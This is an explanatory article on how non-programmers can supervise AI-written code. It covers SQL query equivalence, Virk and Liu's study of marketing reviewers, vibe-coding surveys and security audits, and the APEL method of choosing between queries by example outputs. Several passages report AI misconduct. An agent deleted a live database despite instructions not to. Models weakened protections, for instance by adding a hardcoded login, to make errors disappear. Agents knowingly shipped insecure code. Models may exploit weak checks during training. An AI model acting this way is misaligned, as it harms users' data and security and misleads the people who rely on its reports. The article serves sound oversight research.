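# How non-experts can supervise AI models that write code

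## Why a slightly wrong program can look right

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a request in ordinary English into a working computer program. Many people who make such requests cannot program. These non-expert reviewers know what the program should achieve but cannot reliably judge its code by reading it. Their task is hardest when the program is nearly right, because it runs, its output looks sensible, and it goes wrong only on certain data. Researchers in databases, software engineering and AI safety have looked for ways to help them supervise the model anyway.

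A program follows a list of instructions to turn an input into an output. A database keeps information in tables, which look much like spreadsheets, with a column for each kind of fact and a row for each record. A query is a short program that picks out or computes something from those tables. Most queries are in SQL, the standard language for databases, and researchers call translating an English question into SQL text-to-SQL. A test pairs an input with the output a correct program must produce, or with a property the output must have. For example, a test for a program that adds two numbers might check that 2 and 3 give 5.

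A non-expert reviewer who asks a model for a query has the request, the output on whatever data is at hand, usually an explanation in English, and sometimes a few tests. The code itself is of little use to someone who cannot read it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes AI-generated code as plausible by construction but not correct by construction, meaning that it looks right and often passes a few tests, which makes its errors harder to spot. The paper adds that many users now accept such code with little or no review.

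### The cat-and-dog request

Suppose a school keeps a database of students and their pets, and someone asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. This request comes from Spider, a public collection of questions with SQL answers. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show how subtle an error can be. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) describes the database's layout. The Student table lists each student's ID number, first name and last name, among other details. The Pets table lists each animal's number and type, and the Has_Pet table records which student owns which pet by pairing student numbers with animal numbers.

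A model might propose this query:

```
SELECT Fname FROM Student JOIN Has_Pet USING (StuID)
  JOIN Pets USING (PetID) WHERE PetType = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT Fname FROM Student JOIN Has_Pet USING (StuID)
  JOIN Pets USING (PetID) WHERE PetType = 'dog'
```

Or it might propose this one:

```
SELECT DISTINCT Fname FROM Student
WHERE StuID IN (SELECT StuID FROM Has_Pet
        JOIN Pets USING (PetID) WHERE PetType = 'cat')
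  AND StuID IN (SELECT StuID FROM Has_Pet
        JOIN Pets USING (PetID) WHERE PetType = 'dog')
```

The query with INTERSECT lists the first names of all cat owners, lists the first names of all dog owners, and keeps the names that appear on both lists. Call it the name-matching query. The other one, the student-matching query, checks each student's ID number against the cat owners and the dog owners, and returns a first name only if the same student is in both groups. Here is a small school, with the three tables merged into one for ease of reading:

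| Student ID | First name | Last name | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Jones | dog |
| 2 | Alice | Smith | cat |
| 3 | Bob | Brown | cat, dog |

The dog owners' first names are Alice and Bob, and the cat owners' first names are the same. The name-matching query therefore returns Alice and Bob, although neither Alice owns both animals. The student-matching query correctly returns only Bob.

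If Alice Smith were instead named Carol Smith, the dog owners' names would be Alice and Bob, the cat owners' names would be Carol and Bob, and both queries would return Bob. A reviewer could not tell from that output that one of the queries is wrong.

The name-matching query gives a wrong result only when a cat owner and a dog owner share a first name and nobody with that name owns both animals. If one Alice has a cat and another has a dog, there is still no error if a third Alice has both, since Alice then belongs on the list anyway. The query never omits a correct name but sometimes adds a wrong one, so a reviewer who knows that Bob has both animals and checks for him will find him in either output. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to question a name that is on the list and look up every student who has it.

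An English explanation may not help much either. "Finds the students with cats and the students with dogs, and keeps the first names that appear in both" is a fair description of the faulty query, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a paraphrase of the request. Zhong and colleagues think that even experts would find it hard to pick the right query by reading the code.

### Equivalence and its limits

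Two programs are semantically equivalent if they return the same output on every allowed input, even if their code looks different. The table with the two Alices shows that the two pet queries are not equivalent. It is a distinguishing input, meaning one on which two candidate programs return different outputs. Database researchers usually call it a counterexample or a witness.

If the school's database did not allow two students to have the same first name, the table with two Alices could never arise, and the two queries would be equivalent. So whether the name-matching query is wrong depends on a fact about the data that is missing from the request. A school secretary knows that first names repeat, and may know it better than an outside programmer.

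Two queries can agree on every test in a set and still not be equivalent, because a finite set of tests can't cover the infinitely many possible tables. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), a paper in database theory, gives a small example. One query returns each distinct VIP customer name once, and another returns a name once for every VIP customer who has it. Their results differ only when two VIP customers share a name, so no number of tests on one-row tables would reveal the difference.

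*Bound to be Complete* (2026) explains that whether two SQL queries are equivalent is undecidable in general, so no checker can guarantee both that every pair it certifies is equivalent and that every pair it rejects really differs. Showing that two queries differ is easier because, as *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) notes, it takes only one database on which their outputs differ. Practical tools therefore search for such a database up to some size. If they find none, the queries may still differ on a larger one. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* reports that, in one set of query pairs from the evaluation of the tool VeriEQL, a fifth of the pairs marked "checked" were different. Two of them needed a counterexample of more than a thousand rows.

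Queries that only combine tables and select rows by exact matches are an exception. The same paper proves that if two such queries differ at all, they differ on some database with at most 2^*w* × |*Q*| rows, where |*Q*| is the number of times the query refers to a table and *w* is roughly the number of columns whose repeated values change how often a result appears. For the VIP customers both numbers are 1, so the limit is two rows, which is what the example needs. If an exhaustive search up to the limit finds no difference between two queries of this kind, that proves they are equivalent. The result doesn't cover queries that compute averages or programs in general-purpose languages.

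Researchers face the same difficulty when they score text-to-SQL systems. They compare each generated query with a gold query, which the study treats as correct. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) defines success as agreement with the gold query on every possible database. It approximates this by running both queries on a chosen set of databases, because a comparison on one database lets more wrong queries through. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a single database can miss. It took ten systems that researchers had scored on BIRD, a widely used benchmark with a fixed test database. For each generated query, it searched for a database on which that query and the gold query gave different results. Measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. That drop overstates the models' mistakes, because the gold query was often wrong.

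The errors are also common outside benchmarks, at least in one setting. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study of more than 3,100 rewrites that language models proposed for queries already in use. Roughly a third of the rewrites returned different results from the original queries.

### Where the error comes from

A wrong output can have three different causes, and someone without programming knowledge can do more about some than others.

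The model may have misread a clear request, for example by taking "both a cat and a dog" to mean "a cat or a dog". A non-expert can in principle catch this mistake because they know what the words mean, as long as they can see how the model interpreted them. An accurate paraphrase would show this, and so would an output that lists a student who has only a cat.

The request may also be underspecified, meaning that the correct program depends on a choice the request leaves open. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a less obvious case in BIRD, a question about how many male patients with a certain history of tests and diagnosis did not stay in hospital.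 The gold query counts a patient once per examination, while a generated query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on the official test database. Counting examinations would suit someone studying the hospital's workload, and counting patients would suit someone who wants to know how many people were ill. Choosing between them requires knowing what the number is for rather than how to program, so in this respect the non-expert who asked the question is the better judge.

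The remaining possibility is that the model understood the request but wrote code that doesn't do what it intended. The name-matching query could easily be an example, if the model meant to find individual students and compared the wrong column. People make similar mistakes. One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where the codes "-" and "+-" mark results that are not abnormal. The human annotator's gold query contains a condition that reads, in English, like "the result is not '-' or '+-'". The database treats the part after "or" as a separate statement that is always false, so the query excludes "-" but lets "+-" through. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that the gold query was wrong and that all ten systems wrote queries that differ from it.

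A non-expert cannot diagnose such a slip from the code, and a correct account of what the model intended would only mislead them, since the intention was fine. However, they can recognize a wrong output without knowing its cause. Anyone who looks at the three-row table above can work out that Alice should not be on the list, whether the cause was a misreading or a coding slip. Example outputs can therefore replace reading code to some extent. But someone or something has to find the table with the two Alices first, and a right answer on that table does not prove that the query is right on others.

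### Why the judgments matter for training

A user who accepts the name-matching query gets one bad list, but the consequences are wider if developers use that acceptance to train the model. Developers train models partly on labels, which are examples someone has marked as correct, and partly on rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare or score a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that the raters, or a stand-in for them, would score highly. If the raters see the pet queries only on a school without namesakes, both queries return the same names, and the ratings give developers no information about the error. If the faulty query has the more fluent explanation, raters may prefer it, and training would favour the mistake. A model can also learn to exploit a weak check, which is a worse problem than an occasional mistaken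 label.

Scalable oversight is the wider research problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that stays reliable even after models reach broadly human-level performance. Methods for this are hard to study because researchers cannot tell whether the supervision worked if nobody can check the task.

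In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only score the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code would try to get a model to perform as well at coding as it does with feedback from expert software engineers.

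Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with exam questions and with reading questions under a five-minute limit. On the exam questions, people alone averaged 57%, the model at its best reached 66%, and people who could chat with the model averaged 75%. On the reading questions, the corresponding figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. These results are encouraging, but the experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants counted per task after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. The job was also easier than in the full design, because existing answer keys replaced the experts and participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real reviewer never does. Confidence also exceeded accuracy. Pooled exam answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time.

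With code, the non-experts are people who cannot program, and programmers do the scoring, either directly or through a gold standard they wrote. This scoring is less reliable than it sounds. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited the expert answers in BIRD and in a later version of Spider, and found pervasive errors in both.

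## How non-programmers judge AI-written code without special tools

The simplest way to supervise a model is to read its answer and object if something looks wrong. Anyone who asks a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet already does this, even if they can't read the code behind the answer. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well this works for people in marketing and sales, under conditions designed to favour them.

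### Marketing professionals look for flaws

The researchers recruited ten people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All ten worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a university degree, and used marketing data for business decisions at least once a month. None had professional experience of programming or data science. The job was familiar to people like them, since 18 of 26 professionals in the study said they used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly.

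The eight tasks used 27 weeks of marketing and sales data from a hypothetical TV company. Some were broad questions, such as why sales suddenly peak on certain dates. Others formed a chain, in which the AI first chose a formula for predicting sales and then used it to work out which prices or advertising levels would lead to the most sales. For each task, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote code, revised it until it ran without errors, and explained its methods and results in English. Participants saw only the explanation and listed every shortcoming they could find, including steps missing from the analysis.

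An ordinary user would have had a harder time than the participants in Virk and Liu's study. Virk and Liu read every explanation and corrected it where it was unfaithful to the code or too hard to follow. (Other researchers try to keep explanations faithful by deriving them from the code with fixed rules, as discussed later.) Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Virk and Liu also excluded coding slips like the one in the name-matching query, so the remaining flaws were all in the AI's approach, and someone who reads only the English has a chance of finding those.

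Participants found 79 flaws, and 72.2% of these involved technical content, which is more than their backgrounds would suggest. But many flaws were found by only one participant, and none was found consistently. Virk and Liu called a flaw safety-critical if missing it would lead directly to a poor decision, and each of the ten participants missed some of these.

Several participants discussed a method in general terms without checking its steps. In one task the AI compared two formulas for predicting sales and picked the one with the lower mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. The error was about 134 million. It shows which formula did better, but a manager can't tell from it whether either is good enough to use. Its square root, about 11,600, would at least have been in the same units as the sales figures. One marketing associate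 saw no obvious deficiency and thought it was productive to compare two formulas. A chief marketing officer was more suspicious and complained that there was no data or illustration to back up the results.

Participants were also better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. Most didn't notice that the analysis of sales peaks ignored the seasons, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. Some objections were mistaken. One manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the formula than for fitting it, which would usually make the formula worse.

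### A flaw that needed no technical knowledge

In one task, the AI had to adjust the drivers of sales, such as advertising, "within reasonable ranges" to maximize sales. The AI took this to mean the ranges the company had already tried. Suppose weekly advertising had varied between $10,000 and $50,000. The AI could then recommend $50,000 but never $60,000, even if sales had risen with every increase so far. None of the ten participants asked about spending more than the company ever had, although this is an obvious option for someone who wants to sell more televisions and asking about it takes no statistics.

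The restriction is easier to defend than Virk and Liu allow. A formula fitted to past data is unreliable for spending levels that the data does not contain. A random forest, the type of formula that won the comparison above, makes its predictions by averaging past results, so it cannot predict sales higher than the highest in that data. A careful analyst might have kept the limit and told the manager about it. The manager needed to know about the limit even if it was justified, because advice to spend $50,000 could mean that $50,000 is best or only that the search stopped there. The request was again underspecified, and the manager, who could have explained what "reasonable" meant, did not notice that the AI had chosen a meaning.

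The AI made a more obvious mistake in the same task. One of the drivers it adjusted to raise sales was the number of times people saw a competitor's online advertising, which the company does not control.

### Separate steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu had two guesses about why people overlook such things. Readers might not notice a decision in the middle of a paragraph, or they might notice it without considering that it could have been made differently. To test both guesses, Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 people who met the same criteria. Every analysis appeared as a list of separate steps. In half the cases, each step also came with two alternatives, such as a different measure of accuracy, with a sentence on its advantages. Each participant judged four analyses in each format, so nine people saw each combination of task and format.

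The effect was clearest on a question about price. The AI had to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000.

| Format | Participants who caught the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

A list of steps makes this mistake easy to notice, because a single price appears on its own line below a question about a range. The list by itself made a substantial difference only for this flaw.

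The alternatives had mixed effects. People found more flaws without them on the price question, the choice of a prediction formula, and the effect of promotions on sales. Virk and Liu think the alternatives on these tasks were technical and potentially overwhelming, while the flaws were simple. Reading about other statistical methods would not help anyone notice that the AI had tried only one price. Two participants commented that the alternatives were too technical and focused too much on methods.

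On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, but those flaws weren't directly connected to the alternatives, which were often too technical for them to assess. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives made people think harder about the analysis as a whole. The type of task may also matter, because the example flaw that Virk and Liu list for each of the four calls for marketing knowledge, such as the delayed effect of advertising or the influence of holidays. A reminder that the AI had made choices might be enough to bring that knowledge to mind. However, the alternatives did harm on the promotions task, which also called for marketing knowledge.

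These results may all be due to chance, because the samples were small. If the alternatives did not affect whether people caught the price flaw, and 12 of 18 people caught it, two groups of nine would still differ by at least four catches about 13% of the time. The price flaw also stands out from a long list of flaws, some of which would show a large gap by chance. Virk and Liu describe their evidence that alternatives help as early, and say their samples do not allow definite conclusions about either format.

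The finding that people miss flaws is more reliable. If half of all such professionals would notice the limit on advertising, the chance that ten in a row miss it is about one in a thousand. But ten misses are still compatible with one in five professionals noticing it, so the study is too small to show how rarely they do. It also does not give a false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that a reviewer judges correct, because participants listed flaws and did not have to accept or reject an analysis. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Fewer flaws would then reach a manager, but the remaining ones would not be easier to see.

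### Building whole applications by looking at the result

Many people now build whole applications without the kind of careful explanation that Virk and Liu's participants had. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing what you want, accepting whatever the model writes, and forgetting that the code exists.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, asked 162 vibe coders about their habits. A third had no programming background, a third were novices, and a third wrote, maintained or reviewed code in professional or academic work. Respondents rated statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. These are the median answers on checking and repair:

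| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually runs the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests or reviews the code carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts again after an error instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes gives up because the code is incomprehensible | 4 | 3 | 2 |

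Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences. Professionals run the program and look at the result as much as anyone else. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review of online accounts by the same team, called this habit "run-and-see validation" and described it as equating success with correctness. The groups differ more in what they do when the program fails. A professional can look for the cause in the code, while a non-developer is more likely to ask the model again or give up.

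The groups also differed in how often they check code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always do, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone answered "never". Yet all three groups tended to agree that the code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception–action gap, meaning that people without experience know about the risk but lack the skill to act on it.

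These results are self-reported. Someone who cannot read code may count ten minutes of clicking through an application as careful testing, so the identical scores in the second row may reflect quite different habits. The differences between groups were also modest, accounting for roughly 5 to 7% of the variation in the answers about prompting again and giving up. Group membership no longer predicted any of the answers once the researchers controlled for how much people coded without AI, how many hours they spent vibe coding, and how long they had been doing it. People who coded more without AI still prompted again less often and checked more often. Nearly half of the non-developers never code without AI.

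Recordings provide evidence of behaviour that does not depend on self-report. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven videos of people vibe coding, about 16 hours in total, and 13 videos of people giving their opinions of it. One of the people recorded coding, who was not a professional programmer, spent almost five hours on a web application without opening a file. Of this person's 79 prompts, 43 contained a copied error message. At one point they spent about an hour sending 31 prompts in a row that contained only error messages, hoping the model would eventually fix the problem. They asked the model whether an error was important and needed fixing. They also switched on a mode that let the model run commands on their computer without asking permission.

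This person trusted the code because they had no alternative. They complained of getting the same errors repeatedly and envied senior developers, who knew what the unfamiliar terms in error messages meant. By contrast, a professional whose tests all passed suspected that the model had written them so that they would pass. He inspected the values inside the running program and found a bug.

Lack of skill doesn't fully explain why people leave the code unread, though. One professional programmer in the videos never read it either, and some people said openly that they were accepting everything for the sake of the show. Live streams are performances, and seven are too few to show how common any habit is. Still, *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) describes an earlier study of computing students that agrees with the general pattern. The less experienced students relied more on prompts, while the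 advanced ones more often reviewed and changed the code.

Non-programmers can get further than the five-hour session suggests. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a teacher of 6- to 11-year-olds who built an application for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, tested the application against real needs, and had the model correct the bugs. The paper concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes but can give non-programmers the applications they need without expert help. But the teacher co-wrote the paper and had already completed a course and built more than 20 smaller projects. Her success also shows only that the functions she knew to test worked.

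### What a working screen does not show

Even when the result on the screen is right, the program may damage the data it stores, slow down as the data grows, or give strangers access.

The application in the five-hour session had a race condition, a fault that can corrupt stored data when two operations use the same data at the same moment. Suppose 19 children have signed up for a school trip and two parents each register another child at once. Both copies of the program read 19, add one, and store 20 instead of 21. Each parent sees a confirmation. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one operation wait until the other has finished. The person in the video instead proposed adding delays before the program writes to the database. Delays can make collisions rarer but don't prevent them, so the fault would still corrupt records occasionally and would be harder to catch in testing.

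Damage can also be sudden. Chou and colleagues mention an AI coding agent, a model that carries out commands by itself, that deleted a company's live database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. The owner would have seen no warning on screen before the deletion.

Poor performance stays hidden because people try out a new application with very little data. A program that finds pet owners by comparing every student with every ownership record makes 40,000 comparisons if there are 200 of each. At a million comparisons a second, nobody would notice the wait. With 20,000 of each, the program still returns the right names, but it makes 400 million comparisons and takes nearly seven minutes.

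Non-programmers also cannot see the state of the code itself. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) examined applications from three popular services. On average, about 60% of the lines in three Replit projects were duplicates, compared with at most 7% for v0 and none for Lovable. Lovable's code looked tidier but relied on outdated components, though one unusual project accounts for part of its score. These are too few projects to rank the services. But duplication matters to someone who repairs an application by prompting, because the model may correct one copy of a mistake and leave the others.

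The evidence is strongest for security. In 2025 an official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, documented a fault in the databases behind websites built with Lovable, with a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. The databases had insufficient rules about which users could read which rows, so an attacker could read other people's data without logging in. An owner who logged in and saw only their own data would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the attack bypasses the screens the owner sees.

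Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, measured how common such holes are. They searched GitHub, a website where people publish code, for applications made with Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They kept those in which AI had made the first version and at least 90% of the later changes and lines. They then picked 200 at random from the web applications that were online. AI tools produced four security reports on each, and another AI agent discarded problems that an attacker could not exploit. Two of the researchers checked every remaining case by hand.

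The researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated about two thirds of them high or critical. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. One live platform for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information. That is worrying because doctors with little or no coding experience have started to build their own health applications, according to the review *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026).

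The study by Deng and colleagues shows that these applications worked well enough for someone to put them online, and that nearly all of them had a security hole their owners had not closed. The 91% figure does not show that AI code is less secure than human code, because the study had no comparable set of applications written by people. The researchers also did not know who had typed the prompts, and some of the builders were surely programmers.

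More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) arose because the user didn't ask for a security measure, such as checking what visitors type before using it, and the model didn't add it. The owner often can't see any difference when such a step is missing. Another 8.4% arose when the model removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case, the login service kept failing, so the model added a second way to log in with a fixed username and password. To someone who keeps pasting error messages into the model until they stop appearing, this looks like a successful repair.

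Non-experts can find some security holes by trying things that ought to fail. In one application, the login page looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking the password, because the model had left itself a note to add that step later. The login would have seemed to work when the owner typed the right password, but typing a wrong one would have exposed the fault in seconds. People seldom think to test whether software refuses what it should, and programmers neglect security too. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 57.2% gave priority to checking whether suggested code does its job, and only 12.3% explicitly checked its security. More than half said they accept suggestions because the code looks clean.

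Better displays would not solve this. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that programmers' tests can be ill-suited to non-technical users and recommends visual previews and interactive summaries. Virk and Liu's participants asked for similar displays, and charts might well have helped them judge a sales forecast. But a preview of the faulty login page would look the same as a preview of a sound one.

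Users can reduce the risk somewhat by changing what they ask for. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each application to its state before the mistake, and had an agent redo the job three times under each of several conditions. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. Neither asking the agent to review its own changes (23.8%) nor using a stronger model (26.2%) made much difference. Detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement.

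Across all conditions, the vulnerability returned in 434 runs. In 90 of them, the agent's record of its work showed that it had recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A user who reads the agent's messages might notice the warning, but won't see a comment inside the code without opening the file.

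## Choosing between candidate queries by asking about outputs: the APEL method

APEL (active programming by examples, with an L for language) is a method that Zhong and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2023. It is meant to let people who can't program produce correct queries as training data for models. It takes several candidate queries for the same request, automatically searches for a small database on which they return different outputs, like the table with the two Alices, and asks a person which output is right.

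### From 4,000 queries to 16 candidates

APEL starts by having a language model write many queries for one request. Zhong and colleagues used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. For each request, they gave it 200 different prompts, each containing the database layout and a few solved examples, and collected 20 queries per prompt. They discarded the queries that did not run.

Many of the remaining queries did the same thing in different words. The researchers ran them all on 1,000 random databases and merged those that returned the same output every time. Suppose Codex writes the faulty name-matching query in 25% of its attempts, always in the same form, and the student-matching query in three forms, each in 15% of attempts. Merging the three forms gives the student-matching query 45%, putting it ahead of the name-matching query, which would otherwise be the most common. If two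 queries differ only on some database outside the 1,000, APEL treats them as one candidate and can't separate them later.

The 16 largest groups become the candidates, and each group's share of the attempts becomes its starting probability, or prior. The prior measures how often the model wrote a query, which can differ from how likely the query is to be right. If the model keeps making the same mistake, the wrong query gets a high prior.

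### Updating the probabilities

The annotator sees the request, a small database, up to six different outputs and the option "none of the above", but no queries. APEL could simply eliminate every candidate that returned a different output from the one the annotator chose. But people make mistakes, and a single slip would then remove the correct query for good. APEL lowers the probability of those candidates instead, using Bayes' theorem:

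```
p_new(s) = p_old(s) × p(r | a, s(i)) / Z
```

Here *s* is a candidate query, *i* is the database on the screen, *s*(*i*) is the query's output on that database, *a* is the annotator, and *r* is the annotator's answer. The term *p*(*r* | *a*, *s*(*i*)) is the probability that this annotator would give this answer if *s*(*i*) were the correct output. Dividing by *Z*, the sum of *p_old*(*s*) × *p*(*r* | *a*, *s*(*i*)) over all candidates, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the next round, *p_new* replaces *p_old*.

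Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that an annotator knows the right answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. With three options, a random pick is right a third of the time, so the annotator chooses the correct option with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose the cat-and-dog request has three candidate queries. The name-matching query has a prior of 0.5, the student-matching query 0.3, and the repeating query 0.2. The repeating query is the student-matching query without DISTINCT, so it returns a first name once for every matching student. On the three-row school, the name-matching query returns Alice and Bob (output A), and the other two return only Bob (output B). The annotator chooses B.

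| Candidate | Prior | Probability of answer B | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-matching | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Student-matching | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Repeating | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 gives the last column. The faulty query has gone from the most likely candidate to the least likely. But the probabilities of the student-matching and repeating queries are still in the ratio 3 to 2, and further answers about this table would not change that, because both queries returned the same output.

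To separate those two, the next question needs a school where two students with the same first name each own both a cat and a dog. If the three-row table gains a student called Bob Green, who also has both animals, the name-matching query returns Alice and Bob, the student-matching query returns Bob, and the repeating query returns Bob twice. With four options, the probability of a correct answer is 0.775. If the annotator picks the single Bob, the probability of the student-matching query rises to 0.92. In their study with people, Zhong and colleagues stopped asking once a candidate had passed 0.9. The annotator's answer also settles whether Bob should appear once or twice, which depends on what the list is for and which the request didn't specify.

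### How much a question is worth

Before APEL shows anyone a database, it calculates how much the answer is likely to reveal. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

```
H(p) = − Σ p(s) × log2 p(s)
```

The sum runs over all candidates. Entropy is zero if one candidate is certain, and one bit if two candidates are equally likely. With priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of a database *i* is the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy on average:

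```
IG(i) = H(p_old) − Σ p_old(r) × H(p_new after answer r)
```

This sum runs over the possible answers. The probability of an answer, *p_old*(*r*), is the sum of *p_old*(*s*) × *p*(*r* | *a*, *s*(*i*)) over the candidates. For the three-row school, A and B each have probability 0.45, and "none of the above" has 0.1. The entropy would be 0.61 bits after A and 1.37 after B, and would stay at 1.49 after "none of the above". The weighted average is 1.04, so asking the question would reduce the entropy by about 0.45 bits on average.

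If the annotator never erred, the same question would provide one bit of information on average. Answers A and B would each have probability one half, with A leaving no uncertainty and B leaving 0.97 bits. The annotator's errors therefore remove more than half of the information the question would otherwise provide.

The same measure can be used to choose the next question. After the annotator answers B, asking about the same table again would be worth about 0.19 bits, even if the annotator's errors were independent each time. Asking about the four-student table would be worth about 0.61 bits. A table for a school without namesakes would be worth 0 bits, because all three candidates return the same names for it.

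Expected information gain does not account for how hard a question is to answer, so Zhong and colleagues limit each database to 30 records and prefer the smaller of two equally informative databases. They call the number of records a crude measure of effort, since averaging eight nine-digit numbers takes few records but a lot of work. APEL also picks the best single question each time, which does not always produce the best series of three questions.

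### The search for a small database

There are far too many possible databases to try them all. APEL uses a procedure its developers call fuzz-then-drop. Fuzzing is a technique from software testing in which a computer feeds a program large numbers of random inputs in the hope of exposing a fault. The search works like this:

1. Generate many large random databases with the right layout and keep the one with the highest expected information gain.
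2. Delete a random 5% of its records. If this lowers the gain, try a different 5%, up to 20 times, and if none of them preserves the gain, accept the best.
3. Continue deleting, and pick the most informative version with at most 30 records.
4. Run the whole search three times, keep the best result, and remove tables and columns that no candidate mentions.

The search may not find the best possible database, because it starts from a tiny random sample of all the databases that could exist and can only remove records. If no cat owner in the starting database shares a first name with a dog owner, removing records can't produce the two Alices. The search may also delete one Alice's record early and be unable to restore it. In simulation, deleting 20% at a time or using fewer repetitions gave the same accuracy. Generating one database could take several minutes, so for their study with people,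 Zhong and colleagues had to prepare the follow-up questions for different possible answers in advance.

Random databases can also confuse people. One might place the United States in Asia, or contain only one person when the question is who is youngest. APEL therefore copies its values from a sample database, sometimes with small changes. During the search it also adds decoys to the candidates, such as a query that returns nothing and versions of the real queries with a step removed. The search then has to find a database that separates the real queries from the decoys, so the real queries must return something and each of their steps must affect the result.

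These adjustments can conflict with the search for errors. Zhong and colleagues list two people with the same name as one of the confusing patterns. If all the names in the sample database are different, APEL first looks for a table without repeated names, and drops this condition only if it finds no informative table. The cat-and-dog error appears only when names repeat. APEL could therefore first show a table without repeated names that separates some other pair of candidates, and the annotator might see the two Alices late or not at all.

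APEL can also find differences between queries that could never matter. Sorting people by date of birth, earliest first, gives the same order as sorting them by age, oldest first. But the layout of a database doesn't require ages to match dates of birth, and APEL found a database on which the two sorts differ. An annotator would then have to choose between two outputs based on people whose ages contradict their dates of birth.

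### The test with a simulated user

Zhong and colleagues first tested APEL without people, on about half of the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set. A program took Spider's expert query as correct and always chose its output. It answered up to three questions per request. For comparison, the researchers also let it answer one question about the sample database that comes with Spider. The table gives accuracy in percent, by Spider's own grades of difficulty:

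| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most common query | 87 | 80 | 56 | 45 | 72 |
| One question on Spider's database | 98 | 90 | 83 | 66 | 86 |
| APEL | 93 | 95 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Correct query among the 16 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 81 | 94 |

APEL needed an average of 1.8 questions per request, with databases totaling about 10 records per request. Spider's databases averaged 33,295 records. No annotator could work through that many, so a person could not reach the 86%.

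After one question, APEL was at 81%, below the 86% for Spider's databases, plausibly because a database with thousands of records can separate more candidates at once than one with a handful. APEL made up the difference by asking more questions, though Spider's databases still did better on the easy requests.

The simulation tests the databases but not how well people would read them. APEL reached 75% with human annotators and a corrected answer key, as the next section describes.

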